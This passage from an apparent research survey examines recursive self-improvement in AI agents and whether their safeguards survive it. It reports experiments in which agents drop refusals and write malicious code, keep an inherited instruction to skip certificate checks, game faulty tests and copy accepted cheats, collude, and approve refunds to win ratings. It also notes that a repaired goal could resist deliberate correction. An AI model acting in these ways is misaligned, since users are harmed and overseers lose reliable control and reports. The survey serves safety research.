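The second half, that new tools bring jumps, is still a hypothesis. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have proposed but not run an experiment that would keep the model fixed and compare agents with no tools, agents that can run tests, agents that can also search code, and agents that can build their own lasting tools.

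The self-editing systems offer some hints. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, one agent gained a more precise editing tool, and many of the later successful agents descended from that agent. SICA's SWE-bench score rose from 27% to 47% in the round when it built a tool for finding where a piece of code is defined. But the score fell back to 27% four rounds later and reached 53% in the round after that. The score is based on only 50 tasks, so it is hard to tell a jump from noise.

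### How evolutionary these systems are

The Darwin Gödel Machine has variation, inheritance and selection, and it keeps working relatives of failed agents in case they prove useful. In Boudry and Friederich's terms it is breeding, because people chose the test and wrote the rules that decide which agents reproduce. It differs most from biological evolution in the source of its variation. An agent reads the record of its own failures before proposing a fix, while a mutation in *E. coli* has no connection to the problem the bacterium faces.

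This makes the search far more efficient. The Darwin Gödel Machine found its improvements with 80 new agents, some of which rewrote a whole tool in one step. Random changes to the same code would almost never have produced a working tool. In STOP, the scoring and selection were the same for every model, but only GPT-4 reliably produced improvements, which shows how much the quality of the proposals matters.

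Informed proposals were not enough on their own, since many of the Darwin Gödel Machine's children failed and the system barely improved without its archive. The model could suggest plausible changes but could not predict which would help. These systems therefore support Campbell's view that design and selection differ in degree. They are weak evidence that improvement requires *blind* selection, since none of them relied on it.

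### Whether the improver keeps improving

A rising test score doesn't show that a system is getting better at improving itself. Coding agents can reasonably be expected to improve at both, because editing an agent is a programming task. The Darwin Gödel Machine provides some direct support for this. When the agents edited themselves, 51% of the new agents worked, compared with 33% when the unimproved starting agent made every edit. However, the instructions for deciding what to change stayed fixed and suited only coding. On paper review and on designing rewards for training a simulated robot, the unmodified Darwin Gödel Machine usually made no progress.

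Hyperagents tests the improver separately from the agent that does the tasks. Zhang and colleagues first let their system improve itself on paper review and robot training. They then froze the resulting improver and gave it 50 attempts to build an agent for a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. Its best agents typically scored 0.63, compared with zero for the original improver's best. Transferring only the improver helped much more than transferring only the agent from the earlier tasks, with a gain of 0.62 compared with 0.10.

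The program had acquired general research practices. It recorded the score of every version and kept notes on what had worked, what had gone wrong and what to try next. In one note, it wrote that an earlier version had made the paper reviewer too lenient, and it proposed clearer grounds for rejection.

The difference between 0 and 0.63 makes the achievement look somewhat larger than it was. The first grading agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and the original improver usually failed to fix even that. A grader designed by people scored 0.67 on the same test. When Zhang and colleagues let both improvers continue to edit themselves for 200 iterations, the one with previous experience reached 0.64 and the one without reached 0.61, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experienced improver progressed faster, but there is no clear evidence that it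 could reach a higher score.

Hyperagents therefore shows that a program can improve its improver and that the improvement can carry over to a new subject. But it compares only two improvers, one from before a run and one from a later stage. A test of sustained recursion would freeze the improver at many points in a long run, give each version the same agent and the same number of attempts, and check whether the gains keep increasing. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement, and none of the other systems in the table has demonstrated it over many rounds.

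The frozen language model limits all of these loops. AlphaEvolve comes closest to getting past that limit, because the faster calculation it found helps Google train the next Gemini model, which can then power a later AlphaEvolve. But a 1% reduction in training time helps the next cycle very little, and each cycle takes as long as training and releasing a new model.

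## Whether goals and safeguards survive self-improvement in experiments

Researchers scored the self-editing systems above almost entirely on their capabilities. Fewer experiments have measured whether a system keeps refusing harmful requests or following its rules as it changes. A system can lose such behaviour for at least three reasons. Retraining can make a model forget it. A fault can stay in the system's memory, tools or code and affect later work. The score used to choose which changes to keep can also reward unsafe behaviour or fail to account for it. These causes have different remedies, so it matters which one an experiment supports.

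### Forgetting during retraining

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest set of tests in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They use "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways. One method they tested, Absolute Zero, has a language model invent coding problems and train itself on solving them. They gave models trained this way several sets of harmful requests and had other models judge whether the responses were safe. Every model had become less safe. In a 200-step training run with tests every 10 steps, safety declined gradually.

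The training problems contained nothing explicitly harmful, and dropping its safeguards did not help a model solve them, so forgetting is the most natural explanation for the loss of safeguards. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

Many of these were base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants, so they had fewer safeguards to lose. SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising on the kinds of steps it recently got wrong, is a clearer case. Before this training, the agent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and no longer avoided the websites.

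Retraining does not have to weaken safeguards. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods that reduce a given failure, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method and trained a target model for about 30 minutes to try to raise its scores on safety benchmarks. The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures studied while largely preserving general ability. These methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

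This experiment included safety in the score, whereas Absolute Zero scored only the coding problems. But the agents worked on one failure at a time, in a model other than their own, so it does not show whether a lineage could keep all ten fixes through many later rounds of training.

### Faults in memory and tools

An agent can also become less safe without any change to its model. SE-Agent, another system that Shao and colleagues tested, ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B with fixed weights. It summarises its past attempts at coding tasks and adds the resulting advice to its prompt. After three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, it refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4%, and produced working malicious code for 20.6% of them, up from 0.6%.

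Forgetting cannot explain the drop in refusals, because the same model still refused without the stored advice. Telling the model to treat the advice as a reference, not as rules, brought the refusal rate back up to only 66.9%. The advice itself may not have been faulty, since a long prompt full of practical coding tips might make a model more inclined to write whatever code is requested next, even if every tip is sound.

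*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) shows how accurate memories can mislead agents. In its experiments, agents lost 0.2 points for answering a mathematics problem directly and 0.7 for using a coding tool. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. On a hard problem, using the tool therefore improves the expected score if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. On an easy problem, it would have to raise that chance by more than about 42 percentage points, so skipping the tool is usually right.

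The agents worked through up to five easy problems, with a record of their choices and rewards in the prompt, before moving on to hard ones. Two versions of the model Qwen3-4B had received extra training to use the tool, one from pairs of better and worse responses (DPO) and the other from rewards for correct answers and tool use (GRPO).

| Model | Tool use on hard problems, before and after five easy ones | Accuracy on hard problems, before and after |
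|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |

The extra training helped at first, but just five easy problems cancelled its benefit. The agents had learned a lesson that was correct for easy problems and applied it to problems where it didn't hold. However, a preference for using a tool is only a rough proxy for a goal or a safety rule, and the effect might disappear if the record included some hard problems.

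An agent's stored tools can also carry faults from one task to the next. In 25 cases, Shao and colleagues gave an agent a harmless task for which it might write a tool, then a similar task in which a flaw in that tool would be dangerous. For example, an agent might write a program that unpacks archives and later use it on an archive built to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. In about half of these, the stored tool was insecure. In the rest, the agent used a sound tool carelessly. The models might have written the same insecure code from scratch for the second task, so the result is better evidence that flaws persist than that agents get worse.

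Pu and colleagues describe an experiment that tracked a fault in Hyperagents through successive generations of agents. Researchers added tasks to its benchmark that involved websites with self-signed security certificates, which software normally rejects. In response, the improver added a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later agents inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further evolution on a clean benchmark. The instruction evidently did not lower scores on the clean benchmark, and Yampolskiy's argument about accumulating bugs implies that such faults will persist.

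### Scores that reward the wrong thing

AFlow searches for good ways to combine several calls to a language model. In the version Shao and colleagues tested, the search began with a single call and ran for 20 rounds on coding exercises. The best workflow generated three answers and chose among them. The refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, although the model had not changed and the workflow looked harmless.

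The last step tended to choose the most detailed answer. In one case, it chose code that contacted an attacker's server over code that only printed messages about doing so. The workflow also makes three attempts, so the last step has an alternative to refusing unless all three attempts refuse. If each attempt had an independent 36.3% chance of refusing, all three would refuse about 4.8% of the time, which is close to the observed rate. Attempts at the same request are unlikely to be independent, so the match may be partly luck. The search kept this workflow because it solved more exercises, and refusals did not affect its score.

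An agent can also learn harmful behaviour directly from a score. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which an agent could see its past actions and ratings. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, the agent had approved an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. The failure required both the rating and the memory. This sudden loss of safety resembles the model of a 1% risk per rewrite, while the decline in Absolute Zero was gradual.

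Han and colleagues varied the reward for breaking a rule while keeping the agents the same. Eight agents chose whether to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%; otherwise it fell by 20%. The other agents' capital did not change. Training against collusion helped at first. When four colluders were enough, it reduced the initial collusion rate from 76.8% to 57.1% with DPO and to 35.7% with GRPO.

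Over three rounds, collusion became more common when it needed only two or four colluders to succeed, and often fell almost to zero when it needed six or all eight. In one run with the GRPO model, the number of colluders rose from five to seven to eight. The agents could see everyone's choices and results, so they learned whether the rule was worth breaking. However, in the run that Han and colleagues describe in detail, colluding meant sharing information, which few people would consider a serious violation.

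Another of their experiments was more encouraging. Eight agents bargained over a number for six rounds, some instructed to push it up and the rest to push it down. Agents running Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1-mini broke these roles more often over time. Violations stayed low in a version of Qwen3-4B trained to keep to its role, so experience doesn't always override training, at least over six rounds.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

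Self-improving systems often learn from records of work that passed earlier tests. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested what happens when such a record contains a cheat. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the designs and predictions in advance. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. An agent could pass it by writing code that recognised the test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass. Agents had instructions not to do this and to report the faulty test instead.

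Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests also increased cheating, even with no example to copy. Of 68 agents working alone who were told this, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who were not told and saw an empty record. A flawed acceptance test can therefore encourage cheating before any cheat has passed it.

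Rejecting the cheat helped, but many agents still cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. However the cheat was labeled, the record showed them how to pass a test that honest code always failed. A warning from an honest teammate in the team chat worked well if the cheat had no label, but after the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

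The agents did not modify themselves, so the experiments show more clearly how a fault could spread within a generation than how it could pass to the next. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat in their first record cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. The effect was weak in the closest test of inheritance, where a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. The fresh agent cheated on 39% of problems if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% if the first agent's record had been empty.

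The results also depended on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds after one cheater was planted. In the networks working on a different problem, none of the 3,055 submissions was a cheat.

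### Finding a failure and stopping it

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that decide whether an action is permitted. A fixed language model repeatedly edited each program, usually to make it more efficient, while the researchers recorded every unauthorised action. The programs also had to complete the permitted work, so they could not appear safe by refusing everything.

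The original program checked permission before each action. One optimised version saved the answer and checked again only if the user's access token changed. It passed every test until the researchers added a rule that let someone further up withdraw permission without changing the token. The optimised program then kept acting on permission that had been withdrawn. After this kind of change, 22 of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol were unsafe, while every original program still worked correctly. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often failed to do permitted work, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder remained correct.

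In another 48 histories, the team used the Darwin Gödel Machine's own code for choosing parents and updating the archive. Using scores recorded before the change, the system kept selecting unsafe programs up to the hundredth round in 22 histories, even though each of those archives contained a correct program. With updated scores, all 48 histories produced programs that passed every original test, but 3 of those programs were still unsafe under new combinations of events. An archive therefore protects a lineage only if somebody retests its contents when conditions change, and the same is true of Harris's locked copies.

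The failure also persisted under an apparently cautious rule that keeps the current program if every proposed replacement fails. Zhang and colleagues gave two editors the same 42 failed programs. In 14 of the resulting cases, the current program and both proposals failed the tests. In all 14, the rule left an unsafe program running, whereas returning to the original program restored safety.

Repairs also worked better when they started from the original program instead of the current version. Of 42 failed programs, 14 were still unsafe after six generations of editing the current version, but only 1 after editing the original. The advantage varied between editors, and most of the remaining failures came from one model. In a 12-generation study, lineages with full testing still improved, ending with correct programs that cost over 43% less to run on average, not counting the cost of the tests.

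These results support the flawed-score explanation, because the outdated scores kept unsafe programs in use when safe ones were available. However, the researchers had favourable conditions, with a correct original program and exact rules for which actions were allowed, and developers have neither of these for the goals of a language model.

### Measuring changes in goals

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a general measure of drift. Their system asks Qwen3-8B to answer a question, evaluates the answer, and prompts the model to improve it for up to 20 cycles. A Goal Drift Index compares the current answer with the first one:

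*GDI = 0.38S + 0.29D + 0.21F + 0.12V*

Here *S* is the change in meaning, *D* the shift in the overall distribution of recent answers, *F* the change in format and *V* the change in vocabulary. The researchers learned the weights from examples that people had labelled as drift or not. The system stops if the index exceeds a threshold (0.44 in the main results) or if an answer breaks all of its explicit constraints, such as being valid Python. The next prompt includes any constraints the answer broke, with a request to fix the violations.

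Across 189 tasks, quality scores rose by 18.3% on code, 16.8% on mathematics and 3.8% on truthfulness. Average drift stayed between 0.32 and 0.36. The model never broke the simple formal rules for code and mathematics, but it broke the honesty constraints on truthfulness tasks 170 times, most often by making things up.

This is weak evidence that the safeguards work, because Sahoo and colleagues did not run the same process without them. The paper also gives contradictory figures for the share of tasks that settled down before the limit, 27.5% and 91.5%. More fundamentally, the index measures differences between answers, not between goals. If a model replaces a wrong proof with a correct one, the index rises even though the goal is the same. A model that starts with bad goals and keeps them can score close to zero. Since only the answers changed, the experiment tested repeated revision more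 than the stability of a lineage.

*What Happens When AI Aligns Itself?* (Naam, 2026) examined stated goals directly by letting models edit the documents that define their guiding principles. Every model added rules to be more honest, protect people from harm more diligently, and put the wellbeing of users and society above the interests of the company that made it.

This is evidence against the idea that models will weaken their principles whenever they can. But the documents did change, and a developer who wanted the original principles to survive would count all of these edits as drift, even if many people would welcome them. A stronger duty to protect people could be good or bad, since a model could invoke it to refuse a request for a weapon or to refuse correction.

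A model may also fail to follow the principles it writes. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) quotes Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's internal think tank, as saying that Claude does not always follow its published constitution. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulated one and uploaded malware to a public software library. A stronger test of self-editing would train each successor on the principles its predecessor wrote, measure the successor's behaviour, and then let it edit the principles again.

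### What remains unmeasured

Most of these experiments were short. SE-Agent built up its memory over three rounds, the collusion game lasted three rounds, and the bargaining lasted six. Absolute Zero ran longer, for 200 steps, as did the program editing, for 100 rounds, but each covered only one kind of change. The changes were also small compared to replacing a model with a much more capable one. None of the experiments tested Harris's prediction that selection over many generations can favour systems that deceive their evaluators.

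Language models did much of the judging in these experiments. A model judged whether Absolute Zero's responses were safe and whether agents had used their tools dangerously. Vaid used a fixed program to flag possible cheats, but used models to confirm them. If a judge misses a kind of harm, measured safety can stay level while real safety falls. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by recording what each program did, a method that is much easier to apply to permissions than to honesty.

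*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* warns against treating every safety failure as evidence that a model's goals drift from one version to the next. For example, a model may behave differently when it believes it is in training even if its goals have not changed between versions. Similar faults in several descendants may be inherited, or they may have a common cause, such as the same flawed benchmark. To tell the difference, researchers need to trace a fault through the intermediate versions and test the descendants independently. The survey leaves open whether one version's safeguards survive a long series of different kinds of updates.

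Pu and colleagues found that studies of reusable improvement methods mostly measure gains in capability. Fewer also check whether the same system's limits still hold and whether people can still intervene effectively. They also cite another survey that found little evidence on whether repairs last across successor systems. A repaired system might lose the same safeguard again once it resumes improving itself.

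## Small changes that keep chosen properties fixed

In the program-editing experiments, outdated scores kept unsafe programs in use for up to a hundred rounds. An old proposal builds checks into the self-improving system, which changes a little at a time and accepts a change only if it leaves a stated list of invariants intact. This is meant to prevent "goal drift", a term Goertzel (2008) used in *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*.

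A small change gives the system less to check and usually leaves most unlisted properties unchanged. But a small change to the code can have large effects. Deleting one line, for example, can remove a permission check. Designers therefore also need a way to enforce the properties they want to keep fixed. They can implement a property in a part of the system that no edit can reach, recheck it after every edit, or keep a record that lets the system undo a bad edit.

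### A part that no edit can reach

GOLEM, a design by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, keeps its goals outside the part that changes. Goertzel sketched an early version in *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010), named after a friend's remark that a self-modifying AI needs a traditional Chinese parent to keep reminding it of its original goals.

An operating program controls what the system does. A searcher looks for better operating programs, and a predictor estimates what would happen if the system ran each one. A goal evaluator outside the system scores the possible futures, and the system switches to the program with the best expected score. The system can also replace the searcher and the predictor. A hard-wired tester judges each new predictor by how well that predictor would have predicted the system's recorded past. The tester and the program that runs this procedure never change.

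One of the system's goals is to keep this arrangement, so a program that would dismantle it gets a low score. Goertzel conjectured that such a system would provably keep its architecture as long as the evaluator worked correctly and nobody tampered with the hardware. He did not finish the proof. *GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014) gives an informal argument instead.

GOLEM does not need small steps, because a new operating program can be completely different from the old one. This makes the predictor a weak point, because one that did well on the system's past may do badly on a program unlike any the system has run. If it does, the evaluator will approve a predicted future that does not occur.

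Goertzel thought the evaluator was the hardest part. As the world changes, the details of a goal may have to change to keep its spirit, and something has to judge those changes too. He called this second judge the Chinese grandparent, and accepted that the series of judges must end with people or fixed code. *Gödel Machines* describes a system with no such fixed evaluator. It can rewrite its own utility function, but only after proving the rewrite useful by its current one.

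Keeping more of a system fixed leaves less of it to improve. *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming* (2009) describes this trade-off in terms of levels, where one program modifies another and may itself be modified. More levels make a system more flexible, but less stable and harder to analyse.

### Rechecking old abilities

Schmidhuber's PowerPlay (2011) invents its own problems and can change any part of its solver to solve them. At each step, it searches for a new problem that the current solver cannot solve, together with a change to the solver. It adopts the change only after checking that the changed solver can solve both the new problem and every problem already on its list. It then adds the new problem to the list. Because it tries quick combinations of problem and change first, it tends to pick the simplest problem it cannot yet solve. The new problem can also be to solve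 an old one faster.

PowerPlay therefore cannot lose a listed ability, as long as the checks are accurate. If it rechecks everything, the thousandth change requires repeating 999 old checks, and the first 1,000 changes require about 500,000 in total. But a change that affects only one part of the solver requires rechecking only the problems that use that part, which favors small, local changes.

The list protects nothing else, so a system that invents only number puzzles can lose the ability to write clearly without failing any check. Developers could add their own safety tests to the list from the start, but they would still have to think of each test.

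### Undoing changes that did not pay

The success-story algorithm lets a system try a change before judging it. Schmidhuber published it with Jieyu Zhao and Marco Wiering in 1997. Schmidhuber (2017) includes it in a list of his work on self-improvement that starts with his 1987 thesis, which he calls the first concrete example.

The system can edit the rules it acts by, including the rules that lead to further edits. Before each edit, it saves what it is about to overwrite, along with the time and its total reward so far. Let *R(t)* be the total reward by time *t*, and let *v₁*, *v₂* and so on be the times of the edits still in force. At each checkpoint, the system requires that

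*R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(v₁))/(t − v₁) < (R(t) − R(v₂))/(t − v₂) < …*

The average reward per unit of time, measured since each edit, must be higher than the average measured since the edit before it. If it isn't, the system undoes the latest edit and checks again.

Suppose a system earns 100 points in its first 100 hours and makes edit A. By hour 200 it has 220 points and makes edit B, and by hour 300 it has 320. It has earned 1.1 points an hour since A but only 1.0 since B, so it undoes B. It keeps A because 1.1 is above the lifetime average of 1.07.

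The measured time includes the time the system spends learning and testing itself, so the system will undo an edit that makes it do nothing but test itself. It evaluates an edit by everything that follows, including the later edits it leads to, but it cannot measure what would have happened without the edit. If the tasks became harder after hour 200, edit B may have been an improvement. Undoing an edit restores only the system's code. It cannot restore a deleted customer database or withdraw a published model.

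In bounded recursive self-improvement, a system grows by adding small pieces of knowledge that it can later remove. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel et al., 2013) describes a program that started with a little hand-written code and learned to hold an interview by watching people interview each other through avatars. It learned many small models of the form "in this situation, this action leads to that result", and dropped those whose predictions failed. It could improve itself only within limits its designers set.

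In 2016, Bas Steunebrink, Kristinn Thórisson and Schmidhuber generalised this approach under the name "experience-based AI". Each self-modification is small and provisional, so the system does not have to find a complete rewrite or prove it safe. According to the Future of Life Institute, Steunebrink worried that relying on proofs about a controlled environment puts too much responsibility on the designers and too much faith in the proof. In a 2017 talk with the same title as the earlier paper, *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Steunebrink distinguished the people who build such a system from those who teach it.

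This moves much of the safety problem into the system's education. But experience can remove only pieces that have caused noticeable trouble. The inherited instruction to skip certificate checks, for example, would have survived as long as the agents encountered no malicious websites. The summary of Steunebrink's project in Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, warns that highly intelligent machines might break important constraints by modifying themselves.

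### The two-gate theorem

A system can raise its score with every edit and still lose its ability to learn from data. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) proves when this can happen.

The learner sees labelled examples and chooses a rule from a family of rules to label new examples from the same source. The family's capacity, measured by its VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that its rules can label in every possible way. Suppose the examples are points on a line, and a rule labels a point "yes" wherever some polynomial is positive. Polynomials of degree 1 can label two points in any way, but they cannot label three points yes, no, yes, because each changes sign only once. Their capacity is therefore 2. Polynomials of degree up to 9 have a capacity of 10, so a learner that uses them can match any labels on ten examples, even random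 ones. A perfect match on those ten therefore gives no evidence about the label of an eleventh.

A self-modifying learner can also change its family, for instance by raising the degree. In the paper's model, it makes an edit only if it can prove that the edit immediately increases its utility. But it calculates utility from limited evidence, and a higher degree always fits the available examples at least as well as a lower one. A long series of provable gains can therefore end with a learner that can fit any set of examples but can't predict new ones.

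Wang and colleagues consider every rule the system could reach through its own procedure for accepting edits. They prove that a guarantee of learning from any source of examples survives self-modification if and only if this reachable family has bounded capacity. If the capacity is at most *K*, a large enough sample gives an accurate estimate of every rule's true error at once. If there is no bound, then for any sample size *m*, the family can label some set of 2*m* points in every possible way. Knowing *m* of the labels then gives no information about the others, so no sample size is enough for every source.

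The bound has to cover all the reachable rules together. A family that contains a single rule has zero capacity, but a system that can move freely between single-rule families may reach any rule. Changes to a system's architecture affect the guarantee only by changing which rules the system can reach. A better training algorithm cannot restore the guarantee if the capacity of the reachable rules is unbounded.

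To keep the guarantee, Wang and colleagues propose an acceptance test with two gates:

- Validation: the error on a separate set of *n* examples must fall by at least 2*ε* + *τ*.
- Capacity: the new family must lie within a larger family of capacity at most *K*, which the designers choose before looking at those examples.

Here *τ* is the smallest real improvement worth accepting, and *ε* allows for luck:

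*ε ≈ √((K + ln(1/δ))/n)*

The possible gap between measured and true error counts twice because the old version may look worse than it is and the new one better. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, every accepted edit lowers the true error by at least *τ*, even if the system reuses the same *n* examples for every edit.

The validation gate can require large improvements. Suppose *K* is 100 and *δ* is 5%, and ignore a constant factor in the formula. An edit must then improve the measured score by about 2 percentage points plus *τ* with a million examples, or about 20 points plus *τ* with 10,000.

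As in the stationarity dichotomy, improvement under a fixed cap must end, because each edit uses up at least *τ* of the limited room. Designers can raise the cap as more data arrive, but each new cap has its own guarantee.

The theorem is less decisive for real machines than its "if and only if" suggests. A computer with one terabyte of memory has about 8 trillion bits, so its reachable family always has bounded capacity, at most about 8 trillion. But a guarantee that needs trillions of examples is useless. In practice, how capacity compares with the amount of data matters more than whether capacity is bounded.

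Learning can still succeed when capacity is unbounded. By a standard result in learning theory, a learner that starts with simple polynomials and demands more evidence before using complicated ones would eventually learn any polynomial rule, whatever its degree, though nobody could tell beforehand how many examples it would need. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning often does far better than worst-case bounds suggest. They also describe finding a usable measure of capacity for agents that change several parts of themselves at once as an open problem.

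The guarantee assumes that examples keep coming from the same source and that the system cannot weaken the gates, which it might have a reason to do. The guarantee covers only whether capability stays stable on one measured task, so a system could pass both gates while its goals drift.

### A budget for mistakes

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test. The system selects a promising change using development data. It then freezes the new version, sets the risk of error it will accept, and compares the new version with the current one on fresh data. It adopts the change only if the evidence is strong enough. The system cannot edit the evaluator, the test data or the record of how much risk it has used.

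As in the earlier model of falling risks, the risks of all the tests have to add up to a fixed total. Wu and colleagues originally let the *k*th test use

*6δ/(π²k²)*

where *δ* is the total risk allowed. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on adds up to π²/6, these risks add up to *δ* however long the lineage runs. The probability of ever adopting a change that is not an improvement is then at most *δ*, even if the tests are not independent of one another. Failed attempts use up part of the budget too.

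The table shows how many trials each test needs to detect a gain of one percentage point over a known score, with *δ* set to 5%. The counts come from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray by chance.

| Attempt | Risk allowed | Trials for an observed gain of one point to pass | Trials for a 90% chance of accepting a true gain of one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 17,500 | 57,000 |
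| 10 | 0.030% | 40,500 | 95,000 |
| 100 | 0.00030% | 63,500 | 129,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000030% | 86,500 | 161,000 |

The last column is larger because a change with a true gain of exactly one point shows a gain of less than one point in about half of all tests. If the system must also measure the current version's score by running both versions on every trial, this method needs four times as many trials.

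Later attempts need only slightly more trials than early ones, with each tenfold increase in the number of attempts adding about 23,000 trials in the third column. Shrinking gains matter far more, because halving the gain quadruples the trials needed. If the hundredth improvement is worth 0.01 points, it needs about 635 million trials to pass. A lineage near its ceiling may therefore still be producing real improvements that would take too many trials to confirm.

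Wu and colleagues also prove that acceptances eventually stop in some versions of this scheme. Suppose each test consists of 20 comparisons, each won by either the old version or the new one. If the two were equally good, the new one would win all 20 about once in a million tests. From the 179th attempt on, the permitted risk is lower than that, so even 20 wins aren't enough for the new version to be accepted. Allowing more comparisons in later tests avoids this problem.

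In one experiment, the system adjusted a program for numerical integration over 40 rounds. When it adopted anything that looked better on eight sample tasks, 76.5% of the 2,000 runs accepted at least one harmful change. With the statistical test, no runs did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%. But the test took almost nine times as many comparisons, and a simpler test that allowed a 5% risk each time did equally well with fewer. In simulations where most of the available gains were small, the total budget gave worse final results than the simpler test. Most of the extra mistakes it prevented were adoptions of changes that had no effect.

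They also tested the method on an image classifier. The first change improved accuracy by 11.9 points on 25,000 fresh comparisons, and the system adopted it. The next candidate was 0.4 points better on the development data but very slightly worse on the fresh comparisons, so the system rejected it.

The test covers only the score of the version being adopted. It does not show that the procedure that produced this version is better, or that the version's successors will be better. A high-scoring agent with low-scoring descendants, like those in the Huxley-Gödel Machine experiments, would pass.

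In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) found the budget too strict for small datasets. They compared several acceptance tests for agents that edit their own prompts, memory and workflows, using two language models, three benchmarks and 200 validation examples per benchmark. In 30 runs of 30 rounds each, one version of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted no changes and another accepted three. This is unsurprising, because Hoeffding's inequality requires an observed gain of about 19 points with 200 paired comparisons and a 3% risk.

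The TRUST method limits the share of accepted changes that make the agent much worse, rather than trying to prevent every mistake. With the reported settings, its guarantee is weak because it allows up to 30% of accepted changes, on average, to lose 10 points or more. In practice, only 2.8% of accepted changes failed to improve the agent, compared with 45.6% when the system accepted any change with a higher validation score.

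Yet the greedy rule ended with an average gain of 23.6 points, close to the 24.8 points for TRUST. Nearly half of the changes it accepted were bad, but it also accepted many more good ones than TRUST did. TRUST had a clearer advantage in stability. Its largest drop in performance during a run averaged 0.05 points, compared with 5 points for the greedy rule. Stability matters most if people rely on every version, or if a single bad version can do lasting damage.

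### How far small steps can go

A lineage can drift far from the original even if each version is checked against the one before. If every change may lower a score by up to one point, 30 changes can lower it by 30 points without breaking the rule. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research on updates to medical prediction software, where this gradual decline is called "bio-creep". One remedy is to compare every version with the original as well, as SAHOO's drift index does with answers. A property that a checker can verify exactly, such as always producing even numbers, does not erode.

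Goals are harder to check exactly, but an exact check may not be necessary. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) looked for higher-level goals that would preserve critical invariants while a system changed in ways its earlier versions could not foresee. The original idea was that every deliberate change should bring the system closer to its intended goals. *Goals That Grow Back* (Goertzel, 2026) relaxes this requirement by allowing a change to do some damage if the system repairs enough of it before the next change.

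Suppose each change moves a system up to one unit further from its goals, and repair then halves the total distance. The distance never exceeds 2, no matter how many changes follow. If repair can remove only 0.9 units each time, the system could be about 100 units away after 1,000 changes, even though every step looked harmless. The changes can be larger if there is more time for repair between them.

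Repair here means that the system can rebuild a goal from its memories and habits after losing the explicit statement of it. Goertzel proposes to test this by copying a system, deleting the stated goal and measuring how quickly the goal returns. He has a theory and a plan for experiments, but no measurements yet. Success could also cause trouble, because a goal that returns after damage may also return after people deliberately correct it.

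Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that, given artificial general intelligence, it will be possible to preserve detailed descriptions of goals far into the future without losing any information. This seems right, because computers can store many copies of a description and correct errors in them, as they already do with digital files. But a preserved description has no effect if later versions of the AI misread or ignore it, and the claim that AI-based institutions would keep following it is more speculative.

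### Missing invariants, large jumps and rivals

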